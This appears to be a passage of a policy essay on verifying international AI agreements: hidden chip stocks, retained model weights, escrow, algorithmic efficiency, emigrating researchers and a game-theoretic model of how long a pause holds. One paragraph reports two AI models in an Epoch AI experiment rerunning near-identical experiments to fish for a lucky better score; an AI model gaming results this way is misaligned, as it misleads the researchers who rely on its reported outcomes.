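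But a critic of Plan A thinks researchers will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. In that case, destroying the big factories would add little safety. Another reader, on the AI Futures Project's blog, expected new kinds of computer based on analog physics to start replacing today's chips between 2030 and 2035. That is speculative, but a ban meant to last decades would have to cover computers nobody has built yet.

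### Chips wear out

The reader who proposed dismantling also thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use, and that a covert project could not replace them. If so, a hidden stock can do only a limited amount of computing in total.

If 20% of the working chips fail each year, about a third are left after five years and about 11% after ten. Over its whole life, a stock of 100,000 chips does as much work as it would in 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 years with no failures, or about 8×10^27 operations. That is a fifth of the 4×10^28 in the example, so the project never finishes unless its algorithms become at least five times more efficient. Without better algorithms, a stock of 500,000 chips would only just do enough work before wearing out.

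Wear also weakens Kokotajlo's example. A project would have to hide about 930,000 chips in 2030 to have 100,000 working in 2040, unless it used them sparingly.

The conclusion depends heavily on the failure rate, and the reader gave no source for the five-year lifetime. If only 5% of chips fail each year, 60% survive a decade, and a stock of 100,000 can do about 3×10^28 operations before it runs out, four times as much as with a five-year lifetime. Chips that sit unused probably last longer. Negotiators would want good measurements of failure rates before relying on decay, and data centre operators already have the records.

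### Could the rival answer in time?

After dismantling, a rival that discovered a covert project could not win by starting its own from nothing. In the condition for a timely answer, *d* + *a* ≤ *b* + *w*, its answer time *a* would be the 10 to 20 years it takes to rebuild the industry. If the cheat has 500,000 chips and needs five years, the condition becomes at best

*d* + 10 ≤ 5 + *w*,

so the rival is safe only if the cheat needs a lead of more than five years after it finishes. Virtual arsenals deter because each side can rebuild almost as fast as the other. Dismantling removes that deterrent and leaves governments to rely on finding the project and stopping it by force.

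The proposal would destroy a large share of the chips but not all of them, so a declared reserve could restore some of the deterrent. Suppose each side keeps a million chips under inspection. Those chips would do the same 4×10^28 operations in about two and a half years, so the condition would become *d* + 2.5 ≤ 5 + *w*, and the rival could take two and a half years to notice the cheating and still be safe. But if the cheat had secretly made its algorithms ten times better, it would finish in six months, and a rival still using the old algorithms would be too late unless the cheat needed a further lead of at least two years. So a reserve can make up for a modest number of hidden chips but not for a large hidden advance in algorithms.

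The reserve would wear out too. If both powers run their million chips to provide ordinary services and lose 20% a year, each has about 107,000 left after ten years. If one power also hid 100,000 chips and kept them idle, those chips would go from equalling 10% of its rival's stock to 93%. If it instead ran the hidden chips while the reserve stayed switched off, they would fall from 10% to about 1%.

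A reserve meant to deter should therefore stay idle, like the chips in Plan A's cold storage, and inspectors should regularly test samples. But idle chips would produce no economic benefit, and the staff would get little practice, which is how the United States lost the ability to make Fogbank. The two powers could instead keep one small factory under joint control to replace failed chips. But that factory would spare its host much of the 10 to 20 years needed to rebuild the industry, a weakness shared by the plants proposed for the Authority in 1946.

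### How many chips could stay hidden?

With the factories gone, the only hidden chips would be those someone had kept back at the start. Estimates of their number differ. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, which has used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributes another 1.1 million to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips, or about 5% of the total, unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

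The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. Astral Codex Ten reports the group's estimate that governments could locate 98.5% of chips, partly by using the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Outside researchers cannot demand those records, which may explain much of the difference. The missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 of today's chips. By 2029, it would be three million of the 200 million chips in AI 2040, six times the 500,000 in that scenario's covert project. The two figures are consistent if the 1.5% applies to one country's stock, since 500,000 is 1.5% of about 33 million.

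Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is larger than AI 2040's whole covert project. But a chip that evaded American export rules is not necessarily hidden from the Chinese government, which could presumably find most of the buyers and declare what they hold. Washington, however, could not use its own export records to check that declaration. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, makes this a general objection to Plan A, since each side would have to trust the other's first count of its chips. Dismantling would depend on the same count.

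Searching for the buildings that house hidden chips is reliable only for large sites. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is easy to see from space. Koopmanschap and Barten report that one program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. They cite an estimate from Pilz and Heim's *Compute at Scale* (2023) that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than a tenth of a megawatt, so a smaller hidden site would be hard to pick out among the ordinary ones.

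Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government were trying to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, nobody could fully rule out its existence, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They caution that their 10,000 figure rests on a single public analysis and that intelligence agencies may be better at finding hidden sites. If they are right, inspectors would probably catch a single-site project in the bottom row of the breakout table but could easily miss a project in the top row. A top-row project would be dangerous only after a large advance in algorithms.

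### Layers of inspection

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips it already had. They recommend tracking chips through the supply chain instead of searching for data centres. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) also treats the movement of AI hardware as one of the most promising things to control. After dismantling, there would be no new chips to track. Inspectors could compare the number of chips destroyed with the factories' production records to find out how many were missing, but not where they were.

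Several groups proposed in 2025 to combine verification methods so that each would cover the others' failures. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers. Three rely on hardware: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and staff interviews. The interception devices and sensors help mainly with chips that inspectors have already located, so finding hidden chips would depend mostly on whistleblowers, intelligence and interviews.

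If each of those three methods independently had a one-in-three chance of exposing a covert project, together they would have about a 70% chance. But a government could choose loyal staff and threaten their families, which would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues therefore call the effectiveness of all three methods unclear. However, governments could start using them with relatively little preparation.

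The hardware layers need much more work. Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify rules on data centre computing today but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms may improve quickly, so inspectors would have to cover small data centres as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart also think most methods are years from ready, but point out that on-site inspections can often substitute for missing technology.

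Dismantling would simplify inspection in one respect. Under Plan A, an inspector who finds a hundred thousand AI chips has to work out what they are being used for. Once governments had agreed to destroy most AI chips, any undeclared cluster would be a violation in itself, as an unlicensed uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plans.

### Would either power try?

The reader who proposed dismantling was not very worried about covert projects, because governments willing to blow up their own chip factories would be frightened of AI, and each would know that the others were serious. The reader put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%, and expected the other powers to bomb it if they found it.

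Another reader answered that fear does not remove the incentive to cheat. Each power can gain an advantage from AI slightly more powerful than the treaty allows, so frightened governments would set a lower limit and then break that limit too. The proposer replied that countries sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them. They do, but a treaty that depends on this gives little protection against the governments people worry about most.

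Under the 70% estimate, a covert project has a 30% chance of escaping detection. If it always succeeds when undetected, trying is worthwhile only if the benefit of success is at least about 2.3 times the harm of getting caught. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of a covert project winning under Plan A at less than 10%, so the benefit would have to be more than nine times the harm. A reader of its blog objected that China would gain from signing and cheating even if the covert project failed, because the deal would slow America, but China would get that benefit by complying and would risk losing it by cheating.

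Bombing is the weakest part of the argument, because the powers most able to hide 100,000 chips are the United States and China, both of which have nuclear weapons. The risk of discovery would matter less to a government that did not expect its rival to respond.

The proposer's last argument was that a successful covert project could do less after the chip industry was dismantled. Under Plan A, a superior hidden AI might help its owner seize a few percent of the world's data centres and connect them to an existing economy of robots and drones. Three percent of 200 million chips is six million, twelve times as many as the covert project started with. After dismantling, there would be no such data centres to seize. The owner would first have to build factories, robots and weapons, and other countries would probably notice.

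This advantage of dismantling lengthens *w*, the lead a cheat needs before the rival is helpless. It helps less against harms that require little industry. A hidden AI that could break into military networks or design a pathogen would be dangerous even in a country with no chip factories, and a world that had given up most of its AI might be less able to defend itself.

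## Stored weights and the people who can rebuild

Even if two powers destroyed most of their AI chips and factories, each would still have its old models and the people who built them. Satellites cannot detect either, and neither uses much electricity. Yet they largely determine what a state could do with any chips it had kept back.

### A frontier model on a shelf

Suppose a drawdown requires a company to retire a model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each. The file is two terabytes and fits on a drive or two. An ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second could send it abroad in about four and a half hours.

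Running the model takes much more hardware than storing it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 25 of them, and the text the model is processing brings the number to 30 or 40.

Running many copies takes far more chips. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token takes about two operations for every weight used. Most big models use only some of their weights for each token. If this one uses 400 billion, a copy that writes 50 tokens a second needs 4×10^13 operations a second. Chips generating text may reach only a tenth of their theoretical speed, so each copy would occupy about 0.4 of an H100. A thousand copies would need 400 chips, and 100,000 copies would need 40,000.

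MIRI's draft treaty lets people hold up to 16 H100-equivalents and 1,280 gigabytes of memory without registering them. At one byte per weight, this model takes up two terabytes and would not fit in an unregistered cluster. But engineers can round each weight to half a byte, usually with only a small loss of quality, which shrinks the file to one terabyte. Sixteen H100s could then run about 40 copies. That is too few to support an army or an economy, but it might be enough to design a pathogen if the model were capable of it.

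### Why nobody can prove that a model is gone

Inspectors can check that a state has erased a particular drive by filling it with random numbers and reading them all back. If a two-terabyte drive returns two terabytes of the inspectors' numbers, it has no room for the model, unless somebody built it with hidden capacity. Inspectors who worry about that can shred the drive.

Checking some drives does not show inspectors whether copies remain on others. With plutonium, they can compare a reactor's operating records with the declared stock and look for a gap, though the estimate is rough. Copying a file uses up no material and leaves the original intact, so inspectors have no comparable gap to look for. A model in commercial service will also have been on thousands of servers, in backups and perhaps in other companies' data centres. If a hundred people or sites each had an independent 0.5% chance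 of keeping a copy, the chance that at least one copy survives would be about 39%. A government that wanted to keep a copy would need help from only one engineer.

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of AI agreements into checking that declared uses of computing follow the rules and ruling out undeclared uses, including hidden data centres. They limit both tasks to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of chips running for months. Model weights stored on a drive use no computing, and running forty copies on sixteen chips would fall far below that scale. Whistleblowers might still expose a hidden copy, but hiding a drive takes fewer people than hiding a data centre.

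### Old weights in a frozen world

A stolen copy of the best model normally loses its value quickly, because models that anyone can download trail the leaders by only six to eight months. Under a freeze, the copy keeps its value for as long as the freeze lasts, so a model that would have been obsolete by 2028 could still be among the best in the world in 2040.

The owner of a stored model could also improve it. Developers first train a model to predict text, which is called pretraining, and then use reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had done better in pretraining.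 The companies' tests differ somewhat, so the comparison is rough. Still, someone with an old model can make it considerably more capable without repeating the pretraining, which is why MIRI's draft limits further training of existing models.

A promise to delete can therefore be worse than no promise. Suppose both powers agree to delete their best models, and one of them keeps a copy. It can have the model running within hours or days, so its breakout time *b* is close to zero. The honest side has to train a replacement. If the original took 10^26 operations, 10,000 H100s at half their theoretical speed would need about 230 days. The condition for a timely answer, *d* + *a* ≤ *b* + *w*, becomes

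*d* + 230 ≤ *w*,

so the honest side is safe only if the cheat needs to stay ahead for more than seven months. If each side had openly kept one sealed copy, *a* and *b* would be nearly equal and the honest side would only have to notice in time.

Open retention has drawbacks too. It leaves more copies to steal, and it makes little sense for a model that could cause a catastrophe by itself. For such a model, each government would do better to assume that the other has kept a copy and to concentrate on the chips needed to run it.

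### Escrow, split keys and locked chips

The two powers could put their retired models in an escrow that neither could open alone. They would encrypt each file, destroy the original and divide the key. One simple method divides the key among three holders so that any two can recover it. The key is the number at which a sloping line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point reveals nothing because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere.

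If the powers held encrypted copies of their old models in escrow, they could agree to restore them if the joint successor failed. Escrow would also make it hard to justify a private copy as a precaution against that failure. But it would not prevent anyone from keeping an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

The choice of keyholders is also awkward. If only the United States and China held shares, either could refuse to unlock a model when the other badly needed it. A neutral third holder would fix that, but either power could then open the deposits with the neutral country's help, and would have a reason to bribe or threaten it. The depositors would also have to prove they had handed over the real model, since a well-encrypted file looks like random numbers whatever it contains. Someone would have to decrypt it and run it on machines both sides trusted. Baker and colleagues list small clusters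 of this kind, which both sides could physically guard, among the things governments still need to build.

Designers could also tie weights to particular hardware. The chip would hold the key and decrypt the weights only internally, so a stolen file would be useless anywhere else. Some of the necessary parts are already common, including chips that start only with approved software and chips that keep data encrypted while they work on it. Baker and colleagues nevertheless expect that a determined state could get round such protections until researchers make substantial progress. One side may not trust the other's chip suppliers, and insecure chips may need replacing. Baker and colleagues also advise caution with any verification device that can be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use.

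Even a perfect lock protects only weights that have never existed outside locked chips. Such chips could protect the joint successor if both powers required them from the first day of training, but they could not protect a retired national model, because its developers trained and ran it on ordinary machines.

### Six times less computing every year

A state that had really lost its weights would have to train a new model, which takes less computing as methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much less. It combines 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It then uses three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much capability increases with extra computing when the method stays the same.

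On their scale, multiplying the computing by about 2.7 (the constant *e*) adds 0.168 units. Better methods added 0.297 units a year among the leading models. The computing needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

*e*^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20, and Ho and colleagues do not know why the two differ so much. They also assume that the rate is the same for small training runs as for large ones, an assumption they could not test.

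Overall, the leading models gained about 0.55 units a year, so better methods accounted for a little over half of the progress. If a treaty had frozen the size of training runs but allowed research to continue, models would still have improved every two years by about as much as they did between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief scientist disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had generally guessed higher. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said that a legal threshold of 10^26 would miss some capable models and that the company had recommended 10^25 since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

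MIRI's draft would cap new training runs at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold Anthropic recommends. The table shows how long such a cap would keep a developer from matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 operations would be worth after three years, by 2026 methods | Time until 10^24 operations do the work of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
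| None | 10^24 | Never |
| 3 times | 2.7×10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.2×10^26 | 2.6 years |
| 9 times | 7.3×10^26 | 2.1 years |
| 50 times | 1.3×10^29 | 1.2 years |

At the central estimate, three years of progress would make the cap more than 200 times looser, and a training run within it could produce a model better than most of 2026's Claude releases. The same progress would help hidden clusters. A model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2026 would take about 4.6×10^23 three years later. A hundred H100s at half speed could train it in about three and a half months, using as much electricity as a hundred homes.

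The sixfold figure may be too low for a state that is catching up. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a sixtyfold gain for developers who are matching an existing model. A commenter objected that this result came mostly from models such as Grok 3, whose makers had used huge amounts of computing to make up for inefficient methods. The objection weakens the number as a measure of research progress, but a cheating state that only wants to match an inefficient older model would still get the larger saving.

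Kaplan's disclosure alarmed some people who had hoped to rely on counting chips. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad news for most proposed agreements. AI 2040's Plan A calls for publishing new training methods, on the assumption that inspectors will monitor every cluster big enough to use them. If frontier training needs less computing than Plan A assumes, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another reader concluded that Plan A's pause could not last as long.

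Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that the statement covered most of Claude's models but probably not the strongest. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3×10^26 operations to train, and that it would still take about 10^26 with the better methods developers have found since. On this view, the important number is how much computing the dangerous capabilities need, which nobody has published. This is correct, but a threefold difference in computing amounts to only about seven months at Ho and colleagues' central rate.

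All these projections assume that research continues as before, but a treaty could slow it. If the pace halved, to a sixfold gain every two years, the gain over three years would be about 15-fold instead of 216-fold. The hundred H100s would then need more than four years to finish. The research restrictions in MIRI's draft are therefore as important as the cap itself in keeping the cap effective.

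Experienced staff might help a covert project rebuild fairly well, because finding better methods seems to be expensive. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million hours on H100 chips running at half their peak speed. At an assumed $2 an hour, it would cost around $110 million, roughly 1% of the quarter's spending. Serving customers uses a good deal of the rest, but much of it presumably pays for experiments that help staff decide which run is worth doing. After a drawdown, a covert project could no longer afford those experiments, but with the right people it could start from the results.

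### How much of the knowledge is in people?

Some know-how can be written down. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing secrets. This suggests that other developers could have used the written material, and a government could store similar documents with its weights.

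Other knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody has put it into words and perhaps nobody can. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes this definition from the sociologists of science Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who studied how nuclear weapons spread and interviewed people who designed them. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), they concluded that this knowledge was crucial to the work. They argued that if design stopped and the designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have to do something closer to inventing them than to copying them.

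Physicists' experience with cyclotrons, early particle accelerators, supports this view. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* recounts that in the early years, laboratories managed to build one only with the help of somebody who had already built one elsewhere. But an American experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. The Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, gave them only unclassified information and asked them to design a bomb. They succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*. The two results are compatible because the physicists never had to build the bomb they designed, and tacit knowledge seems to matter most during construction.

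Training an AI model depends more on knowledge that can be written down than on workshop skill. Fogbank, a warhead material, was hard to make again partly because nobody had noticed the impurity it needed, so neither good records nor interviews with retired staff would have mentioned it. An archive of a model's code, data and settings usually preserves even the details nobody noticed, and a team that restored it could repeat a successful run without understanding why it worked. The archive would help less if the old chips had worn out, since code written for one kind of chip often runs badly on another. A new team also could not learn from it how to diagnose the faults that interrupt large runs, or what to try next.

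An experiment that Epoch AI reported in October 2026 gives some idea of what is missing from the written record. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the group gave two AI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training method. The group compared the results with SDPO, a technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to have seen it.

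After the researchers allowed for its slowness, Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gains, apparently by copying techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A state that tried to replace its lost researchers with AI would need experts to catch this behavior.

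The group then tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and gave Fable 5 the paper's full text in a separate run. All three still fell short of the published result. Owen and Bye take this as a sign that having an idea and carrying it out are both bottlenecks, which is roughly what MacKenzie and Spinardi found among bomb designers. The test covered only one method on a small budget, though, and human researchers routinely reproduce each other's papers.

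Owen and Bye also think recent models did far better than models of a year earlier would have. Once a model can do this work well, a stored copy can do the work of a research staff. The uninvention that MacKenzie and Spinardi described depends on people growing old, but a stored model does not age. Powers that want to let AI know-how fade would therefore need to stop before their models can do AI research unaided, and they may not have long to do so.

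### How quickly would the experts disappear?

If governments did nothing, the number of people able to rebuild advanced AI would fall slowly. If a tenth of the leading companies' 5,000 or so technical staff lost touch with the subject each year, about 1,700 would remain after ten years and 600 after twenty. Their skills would be rusty, but without new research their knowledge would not go out of date as it does now.

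Governments that wanted to go faster would have to break up the organisations. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that making disarmament hard to reverse means unravelling a system of materials, skills, institutions and shared meanings, partly by letting tacit knowledge erode. For AI, this would mean closing the laboratories and spreading their teams among other employers, as the reader who proposed dismantling the chip industry suggested. Scattered researchers need time to find one another and relearn how to work together, which lengthens the breakout time *b*, but they are harder to watch than a team in one building.

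### A reserve that can emigrate

Retained talent has some advantages over retained weights or chips. Governments know who most of the leading researchers are, and experts who have gone into other work cannot do much quickly without a large cluster. Both powers would have many such experts, so neither would fear being helpless if the agreement failed. The agreement would also need experts as inspectors, because someone who has never trained a large model would probably miss a disguised training run.

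But researchers can leave the country and take what they know to a state outside the agreement. MIRI warns that even a few of them could make a disproportionate difference there. Suppose an outside state has 1,000 H100s and uses methods three years out of date. If methods become six times more efficient each year, a team that brought current ones would make those chips as useful as 216,000 running the old methods. No smuggling network could deliver that many chips unnoticed. In practice the gain would be smaller, since the newcomers would need colleagues and time, and some of the best methods may not work on a small cluster.

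A member of the agreement could exploit this deliberately by letting its researchers move to a friendly non-signatory country and quietly sharing the results. Inspectors would see some engineers changing jobs and would struggle to show that any government had planned it.

MIRI proposes that member states forbid their citizens and companies to fund, host, teach, supervise or equip banned research anywhere. A researcher who broke the rule abroad would risk arrest. Governments would also discourage people with sensitive knowledge from travelling to hostile states, as the United States already does with staff of some research institutions. These rules should deter people who have families at home or want to come back. They would do less to stop someone who had moved for good, and open societies would find it hard to keep several thousand civilians from emigrating. Israel has killed scientists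 in Iran, but it would be very dangerous for one nuclear power to kill another's.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its unemployed weapons scientists would sell their skills. Physics Today asks where states such as Iran found their experts if they did not hire these scientists. If few scientists left, that is mildly reassuring. But a bomb programme needs an industry as well as experts, whereas a foreign AI project might need only some experts and a modest cluster.

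Paying researchers to stay is probably the most promising measure. MIRI proposes funded posts in safer research for former AI developers, which would also mean a hostile state had to offer more to recruit them. Five thousand salaries of $500,000 would cost $2.5 billion a year, about 25% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. The money would keep people who mainly want a good career. It would do little to keep the few who care more about building superintelligence than about where they live, and they may be the ones an outside state would most like to hire.

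## A model of how long an AI agreement can hold

Stolen weights, published methods and emigrating researchers help a country that is behind in AI catch up, but only while the leader still has something worth copying. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a model on this observation to estimate how long two rival powers would keep to a pause in AI development.

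The condition for a timely answer, *d* + *a* ≤ *b* + *w*, holds when a rival could respond before a cheat's lead became decisive. Gan adds the cost of inspection and the rewards of cheating. With these included, an agreement can fail even when both governments could respond in time, because the necessary inspections would cost them more than the agreement is worth to them.

### Catching up with a leader that has stopped

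In Gan's model, the trailing country, called the follower, improves in two ways. Its own research adds capability at its own pace. Diffusion, which is whatever it learns or takes from the leader, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it adds a lot when the gap is wide and very little when it is narrow.

Both channels exist. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reports, from a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, that Chinese organisations are using the output of leading American models in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic competitors. A LessWrong post by tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, similarly divides China's capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the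 United States, which includes smuggled chips and espionage. It argues that people who want the United States to slow down should ask what the gap between the two countries would become after a slowdown.

Gan's formula gives an answer. Let *r* be the speed of the follower's own research, *G* the gap when the leader stops, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The ratio *u* = δ*G* ÷ *r* compares the two channels at that moment. The follower draws level after

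*T** = ln(1 + *u*) ÷ δ months.

This is because the gap shrinks at a rate of *r* + δ*G*, so the sum of the gap and *r* ÷ δ shrinks at a constant proportional rate δ. The sum starts at *G* + *r* ÷ δ and has fallen to *r* ÷ δ when the follower draws level. Its starting value is 1 + *u* times its final value, so the fall takes ln(1 + *u*) ÷ δ months.

Gan takes the inputs from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up, *u* is about 3.9 and δ about 13% a month, so diffusion initially supplies about four fifths of the follower's progress. This help fades as the gap closes, until the follower is relying on its own research, which is why it needs twelve months to cover a six-month lead.

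The lead is easier to measure than the catch-up time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The twelve-month catch-up time is a judgement, because nobody has observed a leader stopping. The split between the two channels is sensitive to both numbers. If catching up takes twelve months, diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's initial progress when the lead is four months and 58% when it is eight.

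### What a breakout is worth

The two countries agree to stop improving their AI while continuing safety research. At a public review, each decides whether to keep to the pause or secretly break it. In the baseline, each government values survival at 1 and control of the outcome at a further 4, and expects half of that control, worth 2, if both countries advance their AI. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both advance. Advancing lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2.

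| Outcome for one country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not answer | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If a country expects the other to pause, it gets 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If it expects the other to advance, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Each country therefore does better by advancing in either case, so without inspection they race and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer the pause.

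### The price of deterrence

Inspection makes cheating less attractive because a country caught in time ends up in a race, worth 1.0, instead of achieving an unanswered breakout, worth 3.2. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. Once *p* reaches about 32%, that is no better than complying, which is worth 2.5.

Gan assumes that inspectors expose a cheat at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The chance of at least one finding in a window of *W* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mW*), which reaches 32% when *mW* is 0.383. With a twelve-month window, inspectors therefore need a rate of 0.032 a month to have a 32% chance, or one finding every 31 months on average. Halving the window doubles the rate they need.

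Each country pays 27*m* for this monitoring. It will sign only if the pause, after that cost, is worth at least the 1.0 it would get from racing. Each can therefore spend at most 1.5, which buys a rate of 0.0556. The cheapest monitoring that deters is affordable only if

0.383 ÷ *W* ≤ 0.0556, or *W* ≥ 6.89 months.

Below this critical window, no level of monitoring is both strong enough to deter a breakout and cheap enough for both governments to accept. Above it, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed, because a government that expects its rival to race still does better by racing.

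A 32% chance of detection is a low standard, since a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. The arrangement relies on governments weighing the odds as the model assumes, but some leaders would overestimate their ability to hide. To keep the chance of a successful breakout to 10%, the two countries would need 0.19 findings a month even at the start, more than three times the rate either would pay for.

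### Why the time runs out

Gan's pause freezes what AI can do but lets both countries keep adding chips. Compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating two years into the pause has the same gap to close as one that starts on the first day, but does its own research four times as fast. Replacing *r* with 4*r* in the simple formula cuts *u* to about 1 and the catch-up time to about five months. Gan's fuller calculation, which also lets AI speed up research, gives 5.74 months.

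| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Cost of the monitoring needed | What the pause is worth after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so the pause stops being worthwhile between the last two rows. Catch-up time reaches the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter a breakout after that, but neither government would pay them enough to do it. Someone comparing the two countries' best models would see no change during this time.

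These dates apply if the leader can restart its research the day it learns of the cheating. If restarting takes one month, cooperation lasts until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation also lasts until month 10.9.

AI 2040's Plan A would hold AI at the level of top human experts for five years, from 2035 to 2040. By then, chips would be multiplying by about 1.6 a year, compared with fourfold in Gan's baseline. At that rate, the simple formula reaches the critical window after a little over four years, just short of the planned five. But Plan A would also bring China's working compute to more than half of America's, and a follower with more compute catches up faster.

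### Cheaper inspection and shared safety research

The cost of monitoring has a large effect. If monitoring costs half the baseline, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, and cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of a 36-month pause. After that, the pause would end before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice the baseline, the critical window is 13.79 months, which is longer than the follower's catch-up time on the first day, so the two countries never sign. Because Gan chose the baseline cost, the model is better at showing how much cheap monitoring would help than at predicting whether governments will have it.

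The agreement could also require the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and have inspectors check that it does. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the baseline lowers its risk from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6.

That small gain makes the pause more valuable, which makes cheating less tempting and gives each government more to spend on monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months, and cooperation lasts until month 25.5. Checking the safety research would add to monitoring costs, but the change is still worthwhile as long as total monitoring costs rise by less than 27%.

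### Rivals that are nearly level

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins, called the gap between American and Chinese models "narrow and fragile" in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In Gan's model, an agreement is harder to keep when the gap is narrower or the follower depends less on the leader.

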